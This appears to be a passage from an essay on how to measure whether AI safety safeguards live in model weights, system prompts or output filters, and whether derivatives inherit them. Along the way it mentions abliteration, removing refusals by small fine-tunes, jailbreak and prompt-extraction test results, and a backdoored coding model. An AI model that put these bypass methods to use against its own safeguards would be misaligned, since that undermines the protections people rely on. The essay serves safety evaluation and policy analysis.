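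The definition also fails when something prevents a disposition from showing. A glass in thick packing wouldn't break if someone dropped it, but it is still fragile. As *Unfinkable dispositions* notes, Mark Johnston discussed such cases in 1992 and called them masking. An output filter masks a model's harmful tendencies in the same way.

Vendors could also use this idea to argue that the weights are disposed to refuse and that a malicious system prompt only masks the disposition. Identifying the disposition's causal basis, the property that gives a thing the disposition and helps produce the response, helps decide between the two descriptions. For a trained refusal, the basis is whatever training changed in the weights. Software that suppresses the refusal direction while a model runs therefore only masks the refusals, whereas abliteration removes at least part of their basis, so the next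 person who copies the file gets a less safe model.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a disposition can depend on a thing's surroundings. A property is intrinsic if perfect copies of a thing must share it, and extrinsic if the copies can differ because they are in different places. The philosopher Seungbae Park writes that Johnston, Lewis and George Molnar held that dispositions are intrinsic, while Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some are extrinsic and offered a definition with six examples.

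One of McKitrick's cases is vulnerability. *The metaphysics of dispositions*, McKitrick's doctoral thesis at MIT, describes it as being susceptible to harm without necessarily being harmed now. If the flood wall protecting a town collapses, the town becomes vulnerable, although no building in it has changed. Park disputes both the definition and the examples. Someone who thinks all dispositions are intrinsic could say that the town's own dispositions have not changed, and that only the town and wall together have.

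Unlike towns, weights are routinely copied exactly. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but treat some requests differently, so that difference can't be intrinsic to the weights. Every exact copy of Llama 2-Chat has the same tendency to refuse when given the same input and sampling settings. That tendency is intrinsic to the weights, even if it only shows when the input includes Meta's prompt.

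Someone who downloads a model gets only what the weights do by themselves with each possible input, so the philosophical argument hardly matters to them. If McKitrick is right, a copy of the weights behind a filter may have an extrinsic safety that a bare copy lacks, but the download doesn't include the filter. If Park is right, that safety belonged to the whole service.

Lewis, following the philosopher C. B. Martin, also notes that dispositions can come in pairs, where two things are each disposed to respond to the other and produce the response jointly. This idea suits prompts better than filters. A safety prompt and a set of weights can be such a pair, because the prompt does nothing until some weights process it, and the weights may refuse far less without it.

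### Swapping the weights

To find out whether a component has such a partner, a tester can keep the component and replace the weights. If a filter gives the same protection to other weights, the credit is the filter's. If a prompt works only on some weights, those weights contribute to the result. A simple measure of protection is

share removed = 1 − (harmful answers with the component ÷ harmful answers without it)

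The share of unsafe answers a filter removes is a better measure of its effect than the drop in percentage points, because a filter can't remove unsafe answers that the model never gave. DeepSeek's filter removed 95 percent of R1's unsafe answers to jailbreaks and 94 percent of V3's, so nearly all the improvement came from the filter. In percentage points, the drop was 82 for R1 and only 34 for V3, which could wrongly suggest that R1's weights helped.

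Meta seems to take the same view of its own tools, since it writes that developers should use protections such as Llama Guard with "Llama models or other LLMs". Some guards, however, are tied more closely to particular models than others. Meta designed Llama Guard 4 to work with the Llama 4 models, and it shares a tokenizer and an image-processing component with Llama 4 Scout. It might work better with those models, but only testing it with others would show whether it does.

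Two of the models Zheng and colleagues tested were equally unsafe without a safety prompt but differed greatly in safety when given the same one. That difference must come from the weights and the chat formats that go with them.

OpenAI has newer results on how well different weights obey a system prompt. In these tests, the model has an instruction in a system or developer message to keep something secret or not to say a certain phrase, and the user tries to get around it. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model followed the instruction.

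| Instruction to the model | gpt-oss-120b (%) | gpt-oss-20b (%) | o4-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the system prompt secret | 83.2 | 88.1 | 99.3 |
| Say "access granted" only if a secret condition holds | 78.0 | 63.9 | 91.7 |
| Withhold a phrase (system message) | 91.2 | 79.3 | 93.7 |
| Withhold a password (system message) | 96.5 | 94.7 | 98.2 |
| Withhold a phrase (developer message) | 90.9 | 66.1 | 91.2 |
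| Withhold a password (developer message) | 100.0 | 94.6 | 94.7 |

A model would have little reason to withhold a phrase unless a developer message told it to, so nearly all of this protection depends on the prompt. It also depends on the weights, since the larger gpt-oss model followed that instruction 25 percentage points more often than the smaller one.

In OpenAI's tests with known jailbreaks, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini scored within 2 points of each other in every category. But OpenAI warns that a system message may be less effective at stopping jailbreaks when a developer adds it to gpt-oss than when OpenAI adds one to o4-mini. So weights can differ in how well a prompt works on them even when their trained refusals look equally good. Testing a model without a system message would miss this difference, and testing it only with the vendor's prompt can miss weak refusals.

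Swapping one model for a similar one can make safety that depends on the weights look portable. In Tasawong and colleagues' results, Llama Guard 3 removed 62 percent of Gemma 3's unsafe answers and 66 percent of Llama 3.1's when it blocked requests. When it only added a cautionary system prompt, the shares were 38 and 41 percent. The warning looks almost as portable as the block, but it can work only if the weights respond to it, and Gemma and Llama probably respond in similar ways. A better test would include some weights with little safety training. It would also leave out models that already refuse nearly everything, because they leave a component few unsafe answers to remove.

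The test has another limit, because weights can contribute to a protection that isn't included when someone downloads them. OpenAI's activation classifiers read the internal numbers of one particular model and probably wouldn't work on another, so by this test that model's weights contribute to the protection. But someone who copied the weights wouldn't get the classifiers.

A developer can also move a protection from the prompt into the weights. In the *Responsible Use Guide*, Meta describes a technique called safety context distillation. The developer adds a safety prompt to a set of harmful requests, collects the model's answers, and fine-tunes the model on them. The training examples usually leave out the safety prompt, so the model learns to give the safer answers without it. The vendor can fairly credit the weights with any protection that remains when nobody supplies the prompt. Later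 fine-tuning may weaken that protection, as it may weaken any other trained refusal.

### A filter that blocks everything

The claim that a model's weights are safe would be trivial if safety in one chosen context were enough, because any weights are safe behind a filter that blocks every answer.

Even if we exclude such a filter because it makes the model useless, some very restrictive products are useful. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of an app that looks at a picture and can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The system prevents the model from doing anything else, however intelligent it is, so the essay credits the engineer who built the system with its safety. This is correct as long as the restriction holds, and the app's safety is therefore no evidence about the weights.

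In both cases, swapping the weights would not change how safe the system is. The blanket filter removes all harmful answers from every model, and the hot dog app would be just as safe if a coin toss replaced the model. The weights affect how often the app is right about hot dogs, but not whether it can explain how to make a weapon. So the triviality objection shows that safety in one context doesn't always belong to the weights, but it doesn't count against the claim that some weights respond better than others to a safety prompt.

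In a harder case, the system prompt instructs the model to answer every message with the same fixed refusal. A model that follows instructions well would look perfectly safe, while a base model with no chat training would probably ignore the prompt. This difference comes from the weights, but they seem to deserve credit for following instructions rather than for safety, because the same model may be just as likely to follow a system prompt that calls for harm.

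This matters because the person who downloads a model also writes its system prompt. Meta advertises Llama 4 as more steerable, which may mean that a prompt can make it less cautious as well as more. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow a ranking of messages, which helps a host control its users but offers no protection when the host wants harmful answers.

A tester could separate safety from obedience by running the same weights with a safety prompt, with a prompt that asks for harmful answers, and with neither. The attack success rate with neither prompt has to be far enough from 0% and 100% to move in either direction. If the safety prompt lowers that rate about as much as the malicious prompt raises it, the weights mostly make the model follow instructions. If the safety prompt lowers it a lot and the malicious prompt raises it only a little, the weights tend to make the model cautious, and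 the safety prompt strengthens that tendency. A vendor with this second result would have a much better case for crediting the weights.

### If a trigger can condemn the weights, why can't a prompt acquit them?

Suppose a coding model writes secure programs but inserts a security flaw when the prompt mentions a certain company. We would blame the weights, not the prompt, and say they contain a backdoor. A vendor can then complain of a double standard when people won't credit the weights with safety that appears only in one context.

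The vendor has a point about causation. Another model writes ordinary code when given the company's name, so the first model's weights contribute to the flaw. By the same reasoning, if a model refuses more often than others under the same safety prompt, its weights contribute to those refusals.

But "unsafe" and "safe" are different kinds of claim. Let C be the set of contexts that matter and t the highest acceptable rate of harmful answers. Then

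the weights are unsafe if R(w, c) > t for at least one context c in C

the weights are safe if R(w, c) ≤ t for every context c in C

Weights are unsafe if they are dangerous in one context, but they are safe only if they are safe in all of them. These standards are consistent because "safe" and "unsafe" are exact denials of each other. If a vendor could establish safety by picking one good context, weights that are dangerous in another context would be both safe and unsafe. Everyday words work the same way. A glass that breaks when it falls on a kitchen floor is fragile, even if it survives on carpet or in its packing.

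The reply works only if C is reasonable. Like the maximum over contexts, C has to leave some contexts out. Otherwise no weights could ever be safe, and the standard would be as trivial as the filter that blocks everything. One possible limit comes from OpenAI's principle for testing open weights, which covers a reasonable range of changes that a malicious party could feasibly make. The vendor and the critic also have to use the same C. A critic can't count a bizarre set-up as proof of danger and then ignore equally bizarre ones where the weights do well.

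The weights should also make a difference to the harm. If another available model or an ordinary web search would give the attacker the same help, the bad result is a weak reason to call these weights dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend assessing marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technology already allow. In early 2024, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities but substantial for non-consensual intimate images. Models have improved a lot since then, so the first judgement in particular should be reassessed.

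Finding one context in which a model behaves badly also doesn't show how much harm to expect. A backdoor that responds only to a long random string may never cause harm unless the person who planted it uses it. An attacker needs the trigger to work only once, but the safety prompt has to be present in every copy of the model and every conversation, and a host can lose its protection by forgetting to include it.

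Vendors have one honest way to make the safety claim easier to meet, which is to keep C small. While a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer decides which contexts exist, and good results in those few contexts can justify calling the service safe. Publishing the weights adds every context a downloader could feasibly set up, so the same claim can become false on the day of release even though the weights haven't changed.

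## When is it correct to say that safeguards are inherited?

A claim that safeguards are inherited compares two models, so it needs a context for each and a margin, which is the largest rise in harmful answers that the person making the claim would accept. Without these details, two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a derivative inherited the safeguards, as they could about the software firm's 24 percent.

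The table gives a workable definition of each of the four estimands. "Worse" means that the derivative's rate of harmful answers exceeds the parent's by more than the margin.

| Estimand | Inherited | Not inherited | Evidence | What would not follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor context | The derivative is no worse when both models run in the vendor's full set-up | It is worse there | Tests of both models with the vendor's template, prompt, settings and filters | If inherited, that the weights kept their refusals |
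| Bare model | The derivative is no worse when both run in one template, without a safety prompt or filter | It is worse there | Tests of both models that way, with the template and sampling settings stated | If inherited, that either model is safe; if not, that a filtered service is unsafe |
| Average over contexts in use | The derivative is no worse on average, with the same usage shares for both | It is worse on average | Results from several contexts, and an estimate of each one's share of harmful requests | That the same verdict holds in any single context |
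| Maximum over contexts a user could create | The derivative's worst allowed context is no worse than the parent's | It is worse | Equally thorough searches for both models' worst contexts | If inherited, that ordinary users are as safe as before |

The claim about the maximum is the hardest to establish, because either model could behave worse in a context that nobody tried. But if the parent already answers nearly every harmful request in some allowed context, no derivative can be much worse, so the claim is true but gives a host no reassurance.

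For the other three, a test can also be inconclusive. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their compressed copies, using a margin of 5 points. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. An automatic judge found no difference between Llama-3.2-3B and its 4-bit copy, with a 90 percent interval from −3 to +3 points. The whole interval is within the margin, which is good evidence that the copy inherited the safeguards in that test.

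Kaya also labelled a sample of the answers by hand. The difference in those labels was only 0.7 points, but the interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7, which is too wide to show whether the copy inherited its parent's safety. Finding no significant difference is therefore not enough to say that safeguards are inherited, since a small test will often miss a real difference.

A statistically significant increase in harmful answers can still be too small to count as a failure. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share of answers judged harmful rose from 18.0 to 24.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 2.8 to 9.8 points for the increase. The copy is almost certainly less safe than its parent in this test, but the true increase could be smaller or larger than 5 points.

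### Survived, damaged or never passed on

If the parent refuses harmful requests without outside help and the derivative refuses them as often, the derivative inherited the safeguard in the weights. If the derivative refuses them less often, the modification damaged that safeguard. But if the parent needed a filter to be safe, a derivative that runs without one never received that safeguard, and no change to the training would have preserved it. Saying that a safeguard was "not inherited" is therefore often misleading, because it suggests that something went wrong when someone made the derivative.

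Each outcome calls for a different response. A host whose derivative has damaged refusals can retrain it, repair it or go back to the parent. A host who never received the filter has to install one, and going back to the parent's weights wouldn't help.

Safety prompts can produce two of these outcomes at once. Most of the original safety of the Mistral model that Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned came from the prompt, so someone who downloads only the weights doesn't get that part. Fine-tuning also weakened the model's response to the prompt, raising the rate of harmful answers with the prompt in place from 4.5 to 19 percent.

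A low rate of harmful compliance doesn't prove that the derivative kept its parent's safeguard. Someone may have trained it on new refusals, which can bring its rate back to the parent's on familiar requests but leave it weaker on unfamiliar ones. If the training data included refusals, it is safer to say that the derivative matches its parent on this test.

Anyone claiming that a distilled model inherited safeguards also has to name the model used for comparison, because a student could keep its own earlier refusals or acquire the teacher's. The same applies to a merged model, which may match the refusals of one parent but not another.

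### A missing filter counted as lost training

Suppose someone fine-tunes DeepSeek-R1, runs the result without a filter, and finds that it gives unsafe answers to 88 percent of jailbreak prompts. R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9 percent without the filter from DeepSeek's own service, so in the context where the derivative runs, the new weights raised the rate by about 2 points. With that filter, R1's rate was 4.3 percent, and using this figure as the baseline would wrongly attribute an increase of about 84 points to fine-tuning.

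People can make the same mistake in the other direction. If a publisher adds a guard model to a fine-tuned model and compares the result with the parent model without a guard, they will credit the fine-tuning with safety that comes from the guard.

The uneven comparison is the right one for a company deciding whether to move from the vendor's service to its own copy of a derivative. That company would lose the filter. The 84 points measure the drop in safety from the move, but it would be a mistake to say that fine-tuning caused it.

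### Damage hidden behind a strong filter

Running both models behind the same filter avoids that problem, but a strong filter makes the two look alike. If the filter stops 95 percent of harmful answers, a derivative whose rate of harmful answers has risen from 20 to 30 percent will appear to have gone from 1 to 1.5 percent.

With a margin of 2 points, this derivative passes. A tester looking for any difference needs about 290 requests per model without the filter, and about 7,700 with it, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level.

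For a host who will always run the filter, a difference of half a point may be the only one that matters. Relying on that difference becomes misleading when the host publishes the weights and writes that they are as safe as the parent's, because the next person may not use the filter.

### Ratios when the parent's rate is near zero

When the parent almost never fails, two figures are unreliable measures of the derivative's safety, namely how many times more often it gives harmful answers than the parent and what share of the parent's safety it has kept. The table shows results from Lyu and colleagues for the Llama 2 model that they fine-tuned on maths problems in plain chat, this time tested on the 520 direct requests in AdvBench.

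| Template during the test | Parent (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Ratio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.19 | 3.53 | About 18 | +3.34 |
| Alpaca text | 0.19 | 1.54 | About 8 | +1.35 |
| Plain chat | 0.19 | 0.26 | About 1.3 | +0.07 |
| Alpaca chat | 0.00 | 0.13 | Undefined | +0.13 |
| Safety prompt | 0.00 | 0.00 | Undefined | 0.00 |

The parent's 0.19 percent is one request out of 520. If the parent had failed on one more request in plain text, the ratio there would have been 9 instead of 18, and if it had failed on none, the ratio would have been undefined. Either change would have moved the difference by only 0.2 points.

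In plain text, the fine-tuned model gave 97 percent as many safe answers as its parent, but 18 times as many harmful ones. Someone who counted only the safe answers could report that it "retained 97 percent of its parent's safety."

Reporting the difference in percentage points, with its confidence interval and the raw counts, is better. Even a parent score of zero is uncertain, because a model that gives no harmful answers to 400 requests could still have a true rate of harmful answers as high as about 0.7 percent. A tester can also add harder requests, so that the parent fails often enough for the comparison to be informative.

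### One template standing in for all of them

A safety result in one template is weak evidence about safety in others. Lyu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 in the Alpaca text template. On DirectHarm4, the rate of harmful answers rose from 16.25 to 57.50 percent in that template, from 2.75 to 4.92 percent in plain chat, and from 0.00 to 0.08 percent under Meta's safety prompt. A tester who tried only the last two and tolerated a rise of up to 3 points would conclude that the derivative had inherited its parent's safety, and would miss the 41-point rise in the template used for training.

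Changing how the answer starts can have a similar effect. Kaya also sent the models 400 jailbreak prompts and let them begin their own answers. These are the changes in harmful or compliant answers between each original model and its 4-bit copy, according to the judge:

| Test | Llama-3.2-3B (points) | Qwen2.5-3B (points) | Qwen3-4B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts, model begins freely | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |
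| Harmful requests, first tokens supplied | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |

Qwen2.5-3B's copy would have passed if tested only on the jailbreak prompts, despite its loss on the other test. An equal mix of the two tests would also hide the loss, since the average change is about 2 points. The two tests used different requests, so the way the answer starts may not be the only reason their results differ. When Kaya started the answers to the jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", neither Qwen2.5-3B nor Llama-3.2-3B changed significantly.

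Llama's copy seems to have become more reluctant to answer in general, not better at recognising harm. Its 10-point fall looks like an improvement, but the copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks.

The effect on safety also varies among 4-bit formats. Three closely related ones made Qwen2.5-3B less safe by 4 to 8 points when Kaya supplied the first tokens. A fourth, MXFP4, made almost no difference, even though it most reduced the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Q4_K_M, a format for the llama.cpp software, had no significant effect on Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B. Kaya concludes that each compressed copy needs its own comparison with the original. The study covers three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size for larger models, but the advice probably still applies.

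### A minimum test

A tester can avoid all four errors with a fairly small experiment, by running the parent and the derivative in the vendor context and in at least one context in use, each with the filter on and off. With one context in use, this gives eight results. Here is how they might look for the software firm, with 1,000 harmful requests per result and a margin of 3 points. All eight figures are invented, and the parent's 2 and 22 percent and the derivative's 24 percent are repeated from before.

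| Template and prompt | Filter | Parent (%) | Derivative (%) | Difference in points (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's template and safety prompt | On | 2.0 | 4.0 | +2.0 (0.5 to 3.5) | Undecided |
| Vendor's template and safety prompt | Off | 8.0 | 15.0 | +7.0 (4.2 to 9.8) | Not inherited |
| Vendor's template, no safety prompt | On | 5.5 | 6.0 | +0.5 (−1.5 to 2.5) | Inherited |
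| Vendor's template, no safety prompt | Off | 22.0 | 24.0 | +2.0 (−1.7 to 5.7) | Undecided |

The firm runs its model in the last of these set-ups. Its figure is 24 percent, compared with the developer's 2 percent. Removing the safety prompt and the filter from the parent model raises the parent's figure by 20 points, nearly the whole 22-point gap. The firm never received those safeguards, so its training didn't destroy them.

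But fine-tuning damaged the model's response to the safety prompt, and the firm would have missed this by testing only its own set-up. If the firm later added the developer's prompt, expecting the parent model's 8 percent, it would get 15 percent.

Each kind of result needs its own wording:

| Result | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| Survived | "With the vendor's template, no safety prompt and no filter, the derivative's rate of harmful answers was within our 3-point margin of the parent's." |
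| Damaged | "With the vendor's template and safety prompt and no filter, harmful answers rose from 8 to 15 percent after fine-tuning." |
| Never passed on | "The vendor's filter cut the parent's rate from 8 to 2 percent, but it is not in the download, and copies that run without it lack this protection." |
| Same result behind a filter | "With this filter on and no safety prompt, the two models' rates were within 3 points of each other, which does not show that the weights are equally safe." |
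| Undecided | "Without the safety prompt or filter, harmful answers rose from 22 to 24 percent, and our test was too small to rule out a loss of more than 3 points." |

The firm's results support every sentence except the first, which would need a larger test. Anyone using these sentences should also name the request set, the judge, the number of answers, and the template and filter versions.

If a filter only blocks, the test takes less computation than eight separate runs, because the tester can generate the answers once and then apply the filter to the stored text. With 400 requests and five answers to each, that means 8,000 answers for the two models. Outsiders usually can't run a derivative behind a closed service's filter, so they would have to use a published guard model and say so, or ask the vendor to run that part.

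For one published derivative, testing with "several seeds" means sampling its answers several times. A claim about a training method also needs repeated training runs. Training length also matters. Fraser and colleagues saved a copy of each model after each of five passes through the data, and found that further passes left the rate of harmful answers the same or raised it. Testing an early copy therefore doesn't establish that the published model is safe.

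A control helps show how much change to expect from a harmless modification. As controls, Kaya used 8-bit copies, which predict ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals. The judge's verdicts differed between the copies and the originals on 3 to 10 percent of the requests, but the overall rates moved by only about 1 point because the changes went in both directions. So a few requests that the parent refused and the derivative answered are weak evidence of damage unless the tester also counts the changes in the other direction.

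Fine-tuning has no equally clean control. The closest may be an experiment in which Fraser and colleagues trained a small Llama model on its own answers to ordinary questions. This harmed the model's safety much less than training it on the original answers to the same questions, which suggests that new content does more damage than the training process. On one of the two sets of questions, though, the model still ended up slightly less safe than it began.

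The results would be easier to interpret if the tests also included harmless requests and measured the severity of harmful answers. Harmless requests can reveal whether a derivative kept its safety only by refusing more of everything, as Llama's 4-bit copy seems to have done. Severity matters because two models can answer the same number of harmful requests with very different content. Fraser and colleagues scored the toxicity of answers to requests for hate speech, and found that both the average and the worst scores rose when they fine-tuned Mistral. Llama's average changed much less, although the fine-tuned model complied with more requests.

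### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU Code of Practice

Lawmakers have also had to decide when an assessment of one model can replace an assessment of another. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a Code of Practice offers a way to comply. The European Commission released this voluntary Code on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Commission notes that the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, so it doesn't apply to most of the derivatives on Hugging Face.

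An earlier draft of the Code had a category for derivatives called "safely derived models". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used the term in its sample policy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*. Under that policy, a developer that made minor changes to a model it had already assessed could skip some or all of the process if the reasons for accepting the original model's risk clearly applied to the new one. In its *EU AI Act* comments on the draft Code, Hugging Face welcomed the reduction in duplicated effort. The final Code has a different category, and METR (2025) changed its sample policy to match.

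Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the final text of the Code. A provider compares its model with a "safe reference model", which need not be the parent model. The reference model must have completed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published. The provider must also know enough about the reference model. If it belongs to another company, the provider needs access to everything a full assessment would require, including the weights. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model will often lack some of that information.

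The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular systemic risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities. The provider may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
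3. There are "no known differences" in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

A provider whose model qualifies can skip the independent external evaluation, among other duties.

The benchmarks in the second condition measure what a model can do, so a derivative that has lost all its refusals could pass them. Only the third condition covers refusals, and it doesn't explicitly require a new test of them. A provider that never tested for a difference could argue that it knows of none. This argument would be weak, since plenty of published evidence shows that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but requiring a comparison of refusal rates would prevent it.

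The Code's comparison between models seems to cover each version together with its safeguards, as people are expected to use it, which makes it closer to the vendor context than to the bare model. The Code doesn't fix a template or system prompt for the comparison. But under its glossary, one model can have versions with different mitigations, and comparisons between models refer to a single version. Other provisions require evaluations to match the expected use context and the skills of relevant attackers.

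Suppose a provider assesses a model behind its own filters and then publishes the weights. The downloadable version would have identical capability scores, so it would meet the second condition. But it lacks the filters, so it would fail the third condition if the accepted level of risk depended on them. The downloadable version would then not be "similarly safe" to the filtered one, even though the weights are the same. This seems right, and it fits another provision, which requires mitigations to be appropriate for the way the provider releases the model.

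### "Covered model derivative" in SB 1047

California's SB 1047 took a different approach. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, so it never became law. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a covered model was, at first, one whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. A "covered model derivative" could be any of the following:

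- an unmodified copy
- a copy with changes after training other than fine-tuning
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations
- a copy combined with other software

The bill's definition of a derivative covered changes of context as well as changes to the weights. An unchanged copy of the file counted as a derivative, and the bill listed removing safeguards and adding tools among the possible changes after training.

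A model can count as a derivative under this definition whether or not it keeps its parent's safeguards. The bill made the original developer responsible for taking reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. The developer's testing procedure had to cover derivatives and describe how it assessed the risks from later modifications. Under the bill, the relevant context was therefore whatever other people might plausibly do with the model. This is closest to the maximum over contexts, but it also includes new weights.

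It was less clear about filters. The testing procedure had to take safeguards into account "as appropriate", which doesn't settle whether a developer releasing weights could test with its own filters on. Such a test could hardly have been enough on its own, because the developer also had to consider modifications that remove safeguards. Some duties also excluded derivatives the developer didn't control. A developer had to be able to shut down only the derivatives it controlled, and to report safety incidents only for the covered model and those derivatives.

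The bill did let a derivative inherit its parent's statement of compliance. A developer had to send this statement to the state's attorney general within 30 days of first releasing a model, but not for a derivative if it had already sent one for the parent. The parent's statement would have been no evidence that the derivative still refused any requests.

The computing threshold was also a poor guide to lost safety. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model, with the full set of duties. That may be a sensible way to allocate responsibility, but Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals by fine-tuning on 51 examples, which takes far less computing. The clause on smaller fine-tunes also refers to a cost that "exceeds ten million dollars", so read literally, it leaves out the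 cheap fine-tuning that most people do. This looks like a drafting mistake, because the same phrase appears in the definition of a new covered model, where it makes sense.
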